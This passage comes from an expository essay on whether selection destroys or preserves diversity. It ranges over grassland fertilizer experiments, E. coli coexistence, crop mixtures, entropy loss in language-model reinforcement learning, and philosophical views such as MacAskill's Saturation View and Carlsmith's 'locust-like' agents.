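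In *Assessing the roles of nitrogen, biomass, and niche dimensionality* (2022), Band, Kadmon and colleagues combined 630 experiments from 99 sites to compare the explanations. Nitrogen reduced the number of species by about 20%, and only about 2 percentage points of that came from increased plant growth. Once they accounted for nitrogen and plant growth, the number of added resources had a negligible effect. Other nutrients can still matter for some plants. *Forb diversity globally is harmed by nutrient enrichment* (2025) reports that nitrogen reduced the number of species of forbs (non-grassy flowering plants) by 14%, while phosphorus reduced it by 6%, as did potassium with micronutrients.

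A third explanation is that fertilizer helps tall plants grow, and they shade shorter ones. Tan, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Trait‐Mediated Competition for Light Underpins Plant Diversity Loss Under Eutrophication*, tested this on the Tibetan Plateau by hanging lamps beneath the taller plants. After three years, plots with added nitrogen had lost 5.2 species on average and plots with both nitrogen and phosphorus had lost 8.0, but the lamps restored the lost diversity. If diversity depended only on the number of limiting factors, adding light should have made the loss worse.

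Eskelinen, Harpole and colleagues (2022), in *Light competition drives herbivore and nutrient effects on plant diversity*, found that fertilizer reduced the number of plant species in a German pasture by 9.3% in 2017 and 12.7% in 2019. Extra light from lamps offset the loss in 2017 but not in 2019, when fertilizer no longer made the ground darker, so shade can't explain every loss of diversity.

These experiments show that fertilizer usually removes species, but it is much less clear whether it does so by reducing the number of limiting factors. One exception is the grassland studied in *Dominant Species Drive Biomass and Diversity Responses to Nutrient Inputs* (2026), where the number of species rose after some nutrients that weren't limiting growth were added.

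The losses also don't necessarily make different places more alike. In *Local nutrient addition drives plant diversity losses but not biotic homogenization*, Chen, Blowes and colleagues (2025) compared the number of species in single plots with the total across three plots at each of 72 sites. Both fell by similar proportions, so diversity between plots barely changed (an estimated 3% rise, with a range from a 2% fall to an 8% rise). The plots were close together, so we can't extend this result to whole landscapes.

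Some of the damage is reversible. At Park Grass, an English experiment that began in 1856, researchers stopped applying nitrogen to some plots in 1989. Storkey and colleagues (2015) report in *Grassland biodiversity bounces back from long-term nitrogen addition* that these plots recovered much of their lost diversity.

### Bacteria that create new niches

The meadow experiments start with many species and remove some. Microbiologists can start with a single type and see whether selection produces more.

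In *Adaptive Radiation in a Heterogeneous Environment* (1998), Paul Rainey and Michael Travisano grew the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* in small glass vessels of nutrient broth, some of which they shook continuously. In the still vessels, the bacteria diversified within days. The original smooth type lived in the liquid, a "wrinkly" type formed a mat at the surface, where there was more oxygen, and a "fuzzy" type lived at the bottom. In most pairings, a rare type could invade a population of the other. The bacteria did not diversify comparably in the shaken vessels, which had no separate places to live.

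Shaking doesn't always prevent diversity, though. In 1988 Richard Lenski started 12 populations of *E. coli* from nearly identical ancestors in shaken flasks. Every day, researchers move about 1% of each population into fresh liquid with a little glucose. Because the flasks have one sugar, constant conditions and no separate habitats, one might expect the best competitor to take over repeatedly.

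Good, McDonald and colleagues (2017) tracked the populations' DNA in *The Dynamics of Molecular Evolution over 60,000 Generations*. In most populations, two lineages came to coexist for long periods. *Correlated Allele Frequency Changes Reveal Clonal Structure and Selection* (2024) notes that some of these pairs lasted more than 10,000 generations, while new mutations continued to take over within each lineage. So selection kept removing variants within each lineage, but both lineages survived, much as MAP-Elites keeps only the best candidate in each cell.

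The best-studied pair consists of L, which forms large colonies, and S, which forms small ones. *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs* (2023) reports that the two have coexisted for more than 14,000 generations and that no third strain has replaced both. L grows faster on glucose, but S is better at using the by-products that L releases. Feeding on another type's by-products is called cross-feeding.

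Cross-feeding can protect whichever type is rare. Suppose L always grows at a rate of 1, while S grows at 0.8 + 0.5x, where x is L's share of the population. When L is common, its by-products are plentiful and S grows faster than L. When L is rare, S has few by-products to feed on and L grows faster. The mixture settles at 40% L and 60% S, where both grow at a rate of 1.

Selection keeps both types in that stable mixture but doesn't maximize the population's average growth. With 70% L, the average would be 1.045, but S would grow at 1.15 and spread until the average fell back to 1.

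Lenski supplied only one sugar, but the bacteria's by-products became a second food source, so the two types don't break the rule about limiting factors. The daily cycle of plenty and starvation may provide further niches. A simple environment may therefore have more limiting factors than its designer put there.

Other experiments show signs of the same process. In one *E. coli* population in *Parallel Evolutionary Dynamics of Adaptive Diversification in Escherichia coli* (2013), a beneficial mutation quickly took over one lineage, but the lineage then stopped gaining on its rival without any new mutation appearing. If the mutation's advantage had been constant, the lineage should have kept gaining. *Low mutational load and high mutation rate variation in gut commensal bacteria* (2020) identified tens of beneficial mutations in bacteria living in mice, none of which had taken over after about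 3,600 generations. Protection of rare types is only one possible explanation, because the gut also has separate habitats and changing conditions.

Selection can thus create variety as well as remove it when a type's success depends on the other types present. But as with the cooperators and defectors, dependence alone isn't enough. A short plant in a fertilized meadow also depends on its neighbours, but being rare doesn't help it if tall plants replace the other short ones and block the light.

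### Can a mixture beat the best species?

The earlier argument that no mixture can score higher than the best single type assumed that each type's score was fixed. Under that assumption, if one plant species yields 300 grams per square metre alone and another yields 200, an equal mixture should yield 250. But the mixture could yield more than 300 if the species draw water from different depths, or if one is a legume that adds nitrogen to the soil for the other. Zhu and colleagues' rice mixtures gained by slowing a disease.

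Researchers at Cedar Creek in Minnesota sowed plots with one to sixteen grassland species. Tilman, Reich and colleagues (2001) report in *Diversity and Productivity in a Long-Term Grassland Experiment* that after seven years, the sixteen-species plots had 2.7 times as much plant material as the average single-species plot.

This comparison doesn't show that variety itself raised production. A plot with sixteen species is more likely to include the most productive one, which may then take over. Critics of the early experiments called this the sampling effect. In the example above, if the better species took over completely, the mixture would yield 300, which is more than the single-species average of 250 but no more than the better species grown alone. Ruling out the sampling effect as the whole explanation requires a mixture that produces more than the best species grown alone, and many of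 the more diverse plots at Cedar Creek did.

In most experiments, plant mixtures haven't passed that test. Cardinale, Wright and colleagues (2007) combined 44 experiments in *Impacts of plant diversity on biomass production increase through time because of species complementarity*. Mixtures produced 1.7 times as much biomass as the average single species, and did better than that average in 79% of experiments. They beat the most productive single species in only 12%. But the advantage of mixtures grew over time, and Cardinale and colleagues estimated that mixtures would need about five years to overtake the best species, which is longer than many of the experiments lasted.

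A farmer who knows which species will yield most, and cares only about yield over a few years, would therefore usually do at least as well growing that species alone. The case for mixtures is stronger if production also has to be steady. In *Biodiversity increases the resistance of ecosystem productivity to climate extremes*, Isbell, Craven and colleagues (2015) analysed 46 grassland experiments. In unusually wet or dry years, production changed by about 50% in plots with one or two species but by about 25% in plots with 16 to 32. At Cedar Creek, the total harvest was steadier in more diverse plots even though the individual species in them varied more from year to year, because good years for some species offset bad years for others.

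## When lost diversity costs later performance

Diversity kept yields steadier in grasslands and national food supplies because conditions varied from year to year. Where conditions stay the same, losing diversity may not reduce performance. For example, a program that never loses at noughts and crosses doesn't need any other way of playing.

Losing diversity doesn't hurt later performance when the score measures what we want, conditions stay the same, and the search has already found the best option. If one of these fails, the loss can still do little harm if someone can rebuild the missing options quickly. In the hard maze, populations converged before any robot had found the goal. In the 1970 corn epidemic, conditions changed when a new form of blight arrived.

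### Wet years and dry years

Suppose wet and dry years are equally likely, and a farmer resows the whole harvest every year. Type A doubles the seed stock in a wet year but cuts it to 40% in a dry one. Type B does nearly the reverse.

| Seed sown | Growth factor, wet year | Growth factor, dry year | Average | Typical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.20 | 0.89 |
| Only B | 0.4 | 1.9 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
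| Half of each, rebalanced every year | 1.2 | 1.15 | 1.175 | 1.17 |

The typical factor is the geometric mean, which gives the yearly growth if half of the years are wet. A has the highest average factor, but ten wet and ten dry years would reduce its stock to 11% of the original, while the mixture would grow 25-fold. Over twenty years, A's stock grows only if at least twelve are wet, which happens about a quarter of the time. A's average stock over all histories is still 38 times the original, because a few very wet histories produce such large stocks.

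The mixture wins because growth compounds, even though no mixture can beat the best type's average in a single year. If the farmer sold each harvest and bought fresh seed for the same area, the yearly results would add up instead of multiplying, and A alone would earn more on average.

Having both types isn't enough without rebalancing. If the farmer never moves seed between the two halves, each half shrinks as it would alone, and only 9% of the total is left after the same twenty years. Sowing whichever type did better last year doesn't work either, with a typical factor of 0.88, because last year's weather doesn't predict this year's.

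A small reserve can be enough for the stock to recover after a permanent change. If every year from now on is dry and B makes up 1% of the seed, B becomes the more common type within three years. The total stock first falls to about 13% of its original size and then recovers. A farmer with no B loses 60% of the remaining stock every year.

### Moving robots to a new maze

We can test later adaptation by training under one set of conditions and then changing them. In *Novelty Search Creates Robots with General Skills for Exploration*, Velez and Clune (2014) took 50 robots that had evolved with novelty search to solve the hard maze and put them in a larger maze with a different layout. Even before further evolution, these robots explored significantly more of the new maze than robots with random networks. With further evolution, they reached 10 of 14 new goals significantly faster. But robots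 evolved for closeness to the goal did about as well as those from novelty search.

This doesn't show that variety is useless for adapting, because Velez and Clune filled each new population with copies of one successful robot from an earlier run, so both methods started in the new maze with no variety. They also needed 306 runs of objective search to get 50 successful robots, and they left the 256 failures out of the comparison. The experiment is good evidence that novelty search produces robots with general skills, and that objective search does too when it succeeds.

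A fairer test of variety would move the whole population to a new task. Shorten and Nitschke (2014) did this in *How Evolvable in Novelty Search?*, moving populations from easy mazes to harder ones. The damaged six-legged robot is also better evidence, because it had thousands of stored gaits to choose from.

### Early and late collapse in language models

For language models, the timing of the diversity loss seems to matter. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on AIME problems and on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate simulated apps. Runs that lost entropy early tended to end with lower accuracy, especially on AppWorld. Accuracy was about the same across runs whose entropy differed only in the final steps. This would make sense if a model needs varied attempts only while it still has better methods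 to discover.

The table shows averages over three runs with a 32-billion-parameter model. RLOO resembles GRPO but makes only one update per batch of answers. DAPO uses the looser upper clipping limit, and ADAPO adjusts that limit to hold entropy near its starting level. REPO-R adjusts how strongly each update changes unlikely tokens for the same purpose.

| Algorithm | AppWorld: change in entropy | AppWorld: accuracy on the harder test | AIME: change in entropy | AIME: accuracy on 2024 problems |
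|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −57% | 46% | +40% | 51% |
| RLOO | −36% | 61% | +28% | 53% |
| REPO-R | +7% | 54% | +117% | 49% |
| ADAPO | +102% | 58% | +198% | 46% |
| DAPO | +298% | 52% | +519% | 43% |

Higher entropy did not always come with higher accuracy. The most accurate method on AppWorld lost a third of its entropy, and on AIME, accuracy was lower where entropy had risen more. Petrenko and colleagues suspect that the models' developers had already trained them heavily for AIME, which would leave little to discover through exploration.

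They then trained 8-billion-parameter models on a second task, moving them from AIME to AppWorld or from AppWorld to AIME. Models trained with GRPO learned the second task less well than those trained with DAPO or REPO-R, which had kept more entropy. Each model seems to have been trained with the same algorithm on both tasks, and GRPO was also the weakest of the three when AppWorld came first, so lost entropy may not explain the whole gap when AppWorld came second. Lost entropy is a more convincing explanation for the gap when AIME came second, because GRPO did about as well as the others when AIME came first.

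Some entropy collapse comes from rounding in the training software, which developers can fix. When the software rounds log-probabilities to 16 bits, slightly more tokens hit the upper clipping limit. The rounding changes whether a token is clipped in fewer than 0.1% of cases, but when Petrenko and colleagues removed it and switched to a more precise number format, entropy in one DAPO set-up rose instead of collapsing.

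### Why organizations stop exploring

*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) gives a general reason why variety tends to disappear too soon. Refining what already works (exploitation) brings quicker and more reliable benefits than trying new possibilities (exploration), and the benefits of exploration may go to someone else. An organization that learns from its results will therefore drift towards exploitation.

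He simulated an organization of 50 people trying to learn 30 facts, each either 1 or −1. People start with random beliefs, and the organization has an official code of beliefs that starts blank. In each round, people adopt parts of the code, while the code moves towards the majority view of the people whose beliefs are more accurate than the code. Eventually everyone agrees and learning stops, even if some of the shared beliefs are wrong.

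The final consensus was more accurate when people adopted the code slowly, because those who still disagreed with the code could correct it. A mixture of fast and slow learners also did better than a uniform group with the same average learning speed. Before the group reached consensus, the slow learners supplied most of the improvement but the fast learners got most of the benefit, so individuals have little reason to choose to learn slowly.

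March then gave each fact a 2% chance of flipping each round. With a fixed staff, the code's accuracy rose at first and later fell to the level of guessing. Giving each person a 10% chance of being replaced each round kept accuracy moderate, even though recruits knew less on average than the people who left.

The decay depends on the assumption that nobody checks their beliefs against the facts. A company's staff will notice when its product stops selling, however much they agree with one another. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited* adds experimentation to the model and reports that it helps greatly, unless there is too much of it. A little staff turnover still helped.

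### Varied groups and the best individuals

Lu Hong and Scott Page made a stronger claim in *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (2004). In their theorem, solvers take turns improving a solution, each working until it gets stuck. No solver always reaches the best solution, but wherever one gets stuck short of it, some other type can make progress. If the pool of solvers is large enough, its top performers are all copies of the best type and get stuck in the same places. A large enough random group almost certainly includes someone who can continue from each of those places.

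Abigail Thompson objects in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem is close to trivial, because it compares a group of clones with a group that, given the assumptions, almost never gets stuck. This comparison is little help in choosing between a random group and a group of able people who differ from each other. The objection seems right, but the theorem does describe cases of very strong selection, where the top performers are near-copies.

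The theorem also assumes that solvers can take over each other's work without difficulty. Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues model this difficulty in *Paradox of Diversity in the Collective Brain*. If everyone can learn a fixed amount and there are ten fields, a specialist can know ten times as much about one field as a generalist who studies all ten. But specialists in different fields have no knowledge in common, which makes it hard for them to coordinate. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also argue that a society can stay adaptable only by doing less well today than it could, because some of the traits it keeps will suit present conditions badly.

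### Which options to keep

Nobody can afford to keep everything. Weitzman (1993), in *What to Preserve?*, proposes a measure of what a collection would lose with each member. Let d(i, S) be the distance from species i to its closest relative in the set S. The diversity of a set is then

V(S) = max over i of [V(S without i) + d(i, S without i)]

and every single species has the same starting value.

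The black crowned and grey crowned cranes are close relatives, with a genetic distance of 86. The sandhill crane is 384 from the black crowned crane and 392 from the grey crowned crane. With Weitzman's starting value of 680, the three together have a diversity of 1,158. Losing the black crowned crane would reduce this by 86, and losing the sandhill crane would reduce it by 392.

The most endangered species isn't always the best one to protect. Weitzman puts the risk of extinction in the wild within 50 years at 19% for the black crowned crane and 6% for the grey. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing both, and with them a whole branch of the crane family, is 1.14%. Taking one percentage point off the black crane's risk lowers that chance to 1.08%, while taking one off the grey crane's lowers it to 0.95%. Costs can change which species is better to protect, since a point may be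 much harder to take off a 6% risk than a 19% one. The risks may also be linked, for instance by a disease that kills both species.

Weitzman (1998), in *The Noah's Ark Problem*, brings in the costs. Noah has limited room and must rank the species for boarding. According to Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman's Noah's Ark Problem* (2019), a simple rule comes close to the best choice whatever the budget:

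R = (D + U) × ΔP / C

D is how distinctive the species is, U is its usefulness or appeal apart from its distinctiveness, ΔP is how much a project would raise the species' chance of survival, and C is the project's cost. A very distinctive species can rank low if it is safe anyway or if saving it would take most of the budget.

Genetic distance only roughly predicts later usefulness. A breeder facing a new disease needs a resistance gene, and a close relative may carry one that a distant relative lacks.

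### Fewer, more similar cultures

The economist Robin Hanson thinks societies have lost variety they needed. In *Our Big Oops*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that cultural evolution works only if variety and selection are strong enough to keep up with drift and a changing environment. Three centuries ago, the world had hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures, and neighbours soon replaced those that went wrong. Now, in his view, a single elite culture dominates the world, cultures hardly ever die, and activists change norms quickly for reasons unrelated to survival.

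Hanson therefore expects norms to drift into forms that can't sustain a society, with falling fertility as the most plausible example. He exempts technology and business practices, which individuals can still vary easily. He also concedes that the remedies have drawbacks. Dividing the world into insular groups would slow innovation, and restoring selection through more poverty, war and disease would do terrible harm.

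Hanson assumes that selection among cultures used to be strong. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, which isn't a reply to Hanson, gives reasons to doubt this: most large cultures last for millennia, their survival has little to do with any one practice, and they change rapidly through fashion and borrowing. If that is right, modern societies have lost less of a safeguard than Hanson thinks.

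*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks for whom low fertility is a problem. If high-fertility groups such as the Amish eventually replace liberal societies, selection is working as usual. A reply, apparently by Hanson, accepts that the worry is about losing things people in the present culture value. Some cultural variety also remains, since such groups still exist. Low fertility has many possible causes, so it is weak evidence that having fewer cultures does harm.

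### When the score is wrong

Variety can also protect against a score that was wrong from the start, but usually only if someone later discovers the error. Suppose the score has an 80% chance of being right. Design A is worth 10 if the score is right and nothing if it is wrong, while design B is worth 6 either way. Using only A gives 8 on average, and using both equally gives 7. The mixture prevents a total loss but lowers the average. If we can learn before choosing whether the score is right, and B still exists, the average rises to 9.2.

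*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes many systems as having two levels: a fast but possibly misleading score that guides everyday decisions, and a slow test, such as bankruptcy or death, that corrects it. The slow test is hard to fool but provides very little information, because a bankrupt company can't easily tell which of its millions of decisions caused the failure. Good decisions can be identified only by comparing many companies that decided differently, so the slow test needs variety to work.

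Diversity doesn't protect against an error that every option shares. A quality-diversity archive may hold thousands of gaits, but if a flaw in the simulator makes impossible movements look fast, the best robot in every cell may depend on that flaw.

Diversity can add risk when one failure is enough to cause a disaster. If ten different systems each have an independent 1% chance of causing one, the chance that at least one does is 9.6%, compared with 1% for ten copies that always fail together.

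### What can be recovered

A developer who saved an earlier checkpoint of a language model can restore the old policy exactly, including every answer that later training made rare. This loses the benefit of the later training, unless the developer runs both versions or manages to blend them. Without a checkpoint, different prompts and more samples can recover only the answers that the model still gives occasionally.

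Seed banks preserve crop diversity imperfectly. Stored seeds slowly die, so staff have to regrow them periodically, and small plots can lose rare variants to genetic drift. A stored crop also stops adapting while its diseases keep evolving.

A wild population can recover in size without recovering its genetic diversity. Weitzman reports that the wild flock of whooping cranes grew from 16 birds in 1941 to about 150 by the early 1990s. If those 16 had been a random sample of a large population, they would have kept about 97% of its heterozygosity on average, but a gene variant with a frequency of 1% would have had a 72% chance of being absent from all 16.

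Extinction in the wild is not necessarily permanent for cranes, because people can breed them in captivity, though with varying success. If a species has no captive population, there may be no individuals left to breed.

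## Whether variety is valuable in itself

Variety can protect against disease or a misleading score, but this is a reason to keep it only if something might go wrong. Suppose a civilization has found the best thing it can make, can keep making it forever without anything going wrong, and fills all the space it can reach with copies. Some people think this future would lack something important, and others think it would be the best one possible.

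### Constant and diminishing returns

The answer depends on how value adds up. Suppose the civilization gives a share x of its resources to one good and the rest to another. If devoting all its resources to the first good would yield 10 units of value and devoting them all to the second would yield 8, and returns are constant, total value is 10x + 8(1 − x). As with the farmer's average yield, the best choice is to produce only the better good.

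With diminishing returns, total value might instead be 10√x + 8√(1 − x). At the best division, a little more spending on either good adds the same value, so 5/√x = 4/√(1 − x). This gives x = 25/41, so about 61% of spending goes to the better good. Total value is then about 12.8, compared with 10 from spending everything on the better good.

The table replaces the square root with other powers.

| Value of each good grows with | Best share for the better good | Effective number of goods | Gain over producing only the better good |
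|---|---|---|---|
| x | 100% | 1.00 | none |
| x^0.9 | 90% | 1.37 | 1% |
| x^0.5 | 61% | 1.95 | 28% |
| x^0.2 | 57% | 1.98 | 57% |

If returns are nearly constant and there are only two goods, a uniform future loses almost no value. The loss grows with the number of goods. With a million equally valuable goods, spreading resources evenly would produce about four times as much value as putting them all into one good, even if the value of each good grows as the 0.9 power of the resources spent on it.

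Diminishing returns favour variety only if they apply to each good separately. If value is the square root of the whole total, √(10x + 8(1 − x)), the best future again contains only the better good, because whatever raises the total also raises its square root. An upper limit on the value of the whole future therefore doesn't favour variety by itself.

### Wholes and their parts

In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore warned against assuming that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. Philosophers call a whole whose value differs from that sum an organic unity. *Organic Unities* (Heathwood 2013) gives variation as one of the usual examples. If two lives contain the same number of equally good days, but in one of them every day is the same, many people judge the varied life better, even though the sums are equal.

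Chisholm (1986) developed the idea of *bonum variationis*, the good of variation, from suggestions by Franz Brentano and his students. In his example, contemplating a beautiful painting is slightly better than contemplating a beautiful piece of music. Yet contemplating the painting and the music seems better than contemplating the painting and another exactly like it.

Suppose a painting is better than a piece of music, but one of each is better than two paintings. Simple addition can't produce both judgements. If each painting is worth 10 and the music 9, two paintings total 20 and the mixed pair only 19. Diminishing returns can produce both, because if the second painting adds only 4, the two paintings total 14 and the mixed pair still totals 19. Lemos (2010), in *Summation, Variety, and Indeterminate Value*, argues that the importance of variety is a serious problem for theories that sum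 value. Chappell, in *Value Holism*, defends a similar view of populations, in which the value of adding a life depends on what other lives exist.

Robert Nozick used "organic unity" in a different sense, to mean the degree to which something unifies diverse material, and proposed that this is what makes things valuable. On this account more variety isn't always better, because a heap of unrelated objects has diversity but little unity. The account's implications for a universe full of copies of one symphony are less clear, because each copy unifies a great deal of diverse material but the collection has hardly any diversity to unify.

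### Replaying the best experience

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) describes a mind with almost every human value except boredom. It finds one highly optimized experience and replays it forever. Yudkowsky thinks leaving out this one value would be enough to ruin the future.

He also argues that we can't expect other intelligent agents to share our boredom. An agent with a fixed goal explores only while it expects to find something sufficiently better, then keeps exploiting the best option it has found. Humans want novelty for its own sake because of how we happened to evolve.

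A total hedonist, who thinks the value of a future is the sum of the pleasure in it minus the pain, would reply that the endless replay loses nothing, since each repetition feels as good as the first and anything else would have felt worse. A commenter on *The Saturation View: Some Responses* (2026) argues similarly from their own preferences. They would choose an amazing experience over a slightly less amazing one if they had no memory of having had either, and someone who made that choice every time would get the endless replay.

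William MacAskill, who wrote those responses, asks us to choose a whole life in advance instead. Many people would prefer a wide range of wonderful experiences to their single best moment repeated, even if they could never get bored.

These thought experiments can't settle the dispute, because each assumes part of an answer. If we choose one moment at a time, we will always pick the best one. If we choose a whole life, we can care about how the moments fit together, but someone who thinks a life is only the sum of its moments will regard that as a mistake.

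### The Saturation View

MacAskill and Christian Tarsney developed a formal theory of the value of variety. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) introduces the theory with two worlds of the same size. In Variety, a vast number of people lead excellent and very different lives, some slightly better than others. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety.

Most theories of population ethics imply that Homogeneity is better than Variety. If everyone in Variety were raised to the level of its best-off person, nobody would be worse off and many would be better off, so this should be an improvement. The improved world has the same welfare levels as Homogeneity, so a theory that ranks worlds only by those levels must rank the two equally. Homogeneity is therefore better than the original Variety. The choice could become practical if people learn to build digital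 minds, which they could copy perfectly in enormous numbers.

The Saturation View avoids this conclusion by giving diminishing returns to similar experiences. In a toy version, nine types of experience form a three-by-three grid. An experience of any type except the central one spreads its welfare equally over its own cell and the adjacent cells. A cell that receives x units of welfare is worth x/(x + 1).

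Suppose people have 54 units of welfare from the type in the middle of the top row. Six cells receive 9 units each, for a total value of 5.4. Another 54 units of the same type would add only 0.28, while 54 units from the middle of the bottom row would add 2.84. The total value always stays below 6 in a world with only this type, but it can come close to 9 in a varied one.

MacAskill also appeals to how we value other things. The original of a great sculpture seems to matter more than its thousandth replica, and the first journey to the South Pole more than the thousandth. But welfare may differ from achievement, because the thousandth person to feel joy feels as much of it as the first, while the thousandth person to reach the Pole has not discovered a route.

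Elliott Thornley objects that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people's lives worse and nobody's better. MacAskill accepts this but answers that the value lies in the overall pattern, just as art or nature might have value apart from anyone's welfare. *The Reified Referent* replies that a pattern that nobody may ever experience has no value in itself, and that valuing it amounts to inventing someone to experience it.

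MacAskill's comparison with a single life is weakest in that a person who chooses a varied life lives all of it, while no one lives all the lives in a varied universe. He suggests that, morally speaking, we might all be living one life, but a reader who rejects that idea has much less reason to extend a preference for a varied life to the universe.

The theory also depends on which experiences count as similar. MacAskill says that for now we should treat the distances between types as mathematical structures that give the results he wants, rather than as independent facts. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* criticizes him for fitting the theory to his own intuitions. Fitting a theory to intuitions is common in ethics, but the resulting theory can't provide much independent support for those intuitions.

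### Are two identical experiences really two?

Copies might also add less value because two brains in exactly the same state might share one experience. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, calls this view Unification. If it is true, copying a happy mind creates no additional happiness. Bostrom argues instead for Duplication, the view that there are two experiences. Under Unification, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so pain would give us no reason to avoid making the copy.

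Someone can accept Duplication and still think that the second experience adds less value than the first. Unification is little help to people who want a varied future. MacAskill points out that if we accept it and simply add up the value of lives, the best future contains a huge number of lives that differ only in trivial details.

### Boredom, uncertainty and varied tortures

We may like variety only because of how repetition affects us. Heathwood reports Fred Feldman's reply that the boredom caused by sameness may explain the judgement about the two lives. A commenter on *The Saturation View*, a forum post that summarizes the theory, calls the preference for Variety double counting, because the welfare levels in the example already include any harm from monotony.

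This explanation is plausible but hard to test. When the example rules out boredom, some people stop preferring variety, but MacAskill and others still prefer it. They may value variety for its own sake, or they may be unable to imagine endless repetition without also imagining boredom.

Uncertainty about what is good might also explain the preference for variety. But if returns are constant, a mixture usually lowers the average result, as it does when a score might be wrong. A mixture makes sense mainly if we particularly want to avoid ending up with nothing, or if we expect to learn more and can still change course.

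The idea that variety is good in itself is harder to defend when the experiences are bad. Another commenter on the forum post compares endless torture with an alternation between that torture and a slightly worse one. The alternation has more variety but also more suffering, and the variety does nothing to make up for it.

MacAskill compares Diverse Hell, where everyone suffers a different torture, with Uniform Hell, where everyone is a copy of the worst-off person in Diverse Hell. He has a weak intuition that Diverse Hell is worse. If that is right, variety makes good worlds better and bad worlds worse, so the range of good or bad things matters rather than variety as such.

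Treating suffering the same way as happiness leads to what MacAskill calls the "cheap suffering" problem. In the toy version, doubling the original 54 units in a world of suffering would make it only about 5% worse if the new suffering was of the same type, even though the new victims would suffer just as much as the earlier ones. MacAskill considers the theory's handling of very bad worlds the strongest argument against it.

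Letting suffering add up without limit avoids this, but because happiness would still have an upper limit, even a tiny chance of enough suffering could outweigh a near-certainty of the best possible future. Classing all suffering as a single type would make varied and uniform tortures equally bad, but if returns still diminished, additional suffering would still count for less.

### How narrow is the target?

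MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) that only a narrow range of likely futures would achieve most of the possible value, unless people make serious, coordinated efforts to bring about the best outcomes. They consider both linear views, on which value rises in proportion to resources, and bounded views, on which value has an upper limit.

A linear view could make the target narrow. Suppose the best use of resources is a hundred times as valuable as the next best. A civilization that spends 1% of its resources on the best use and 99% on the next best achieves only about 2% of the possible value.

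An upper limit on value can allow more futures to come close to the best possible, because a civilization might get near the limit while using many of its resources badly. But this isn't true of every bounded view. MacAskill notes that on the Saturation View, even a future of joyful and highly diverse lives could achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if all of them were based on human life and none resembled the lives of AIs or aliens.

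A narrow target can still be a likely outcome. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, yet aircraft are common because engineers aim for those shapes. Katja Grace replies to Yudkowsky that it doesn't seem so hard to specify something much better than endless repetition. Even a small fraction of the greatest possible value could be enormous by present standards.

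If everyone chose the best life for themselves, they might all choose the same one, as farmers do when they all plant the best crop variety. The future could then be uniform even if nobody wanted that. MacAskill suggests that people who value diversity could avoid this by agreeing that different groups will live differently.

### Competition for growth alone

Competition could select a single objective that nobody would choose on reflection. In the talk *Can Goodness Compete?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith begins with the "strategy-stealing assumption", the idea that agents with good values can copy their rivals' strategies. An agent that wants happy lives and one that wants paperclips can gather resources in the same way and differ only in how they eventually use them. If so, good values are not a competitive disadvantage.

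The assumption fails against agents that value growth itself, which Carlsmith calls "locust-like". They might burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. An agent that wanted to use the galaxy for something else wouldn't do this, so it could fall behind. Two agents that dislike waste can agree to stop burning resources, but locust-like agents would have no reason to agree, because they want to consume resources.

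How much is lost this way depends partly on whether defence is easier than attack in space. One commenter on the talk thinks there is perhaps an 80% chance that defence is easier, and estimates that leaving locusts unchecked would reduce the expected value of the future by about 20%. Carlsmith is less confident that defence is easier. He also concedes that he chose the rival values to make the problem difficult, and that real competition may never produce them.

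An audience member also objected that markets often reward people for giving others what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets respond to whoever has resources, so they would serve agents with worthless aims just as well if those agents could pay.

Even if the locusts won, the result might not be uniform. Competition could settle on a single best design, but Carlsmith also considers a world where strategies keep changing, more like an ecosystem. He notes that there may be no single ranking of competitors, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land. Variety could then survive selection for growth, as it did in Lenski's flasks.

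Whether such a world would have any value is a separate question. Carlsmith thinks consciousness may come with any sufficiently intelligent, self-reflective mind, in which case a locust world would contain a lot of it. But if the locusts aren't conscious and only experiences have value, a thousand kinds of locust would be worth no more than one.

Carlsmith tentatively concludes that the best futures would require a good deal of restraint on competition. One way to restrain it is to forbid anyone to create agents with locust-like values, but enforcing that could take intense central control. He warns that such control might itself bring stagnation and homogeneity.
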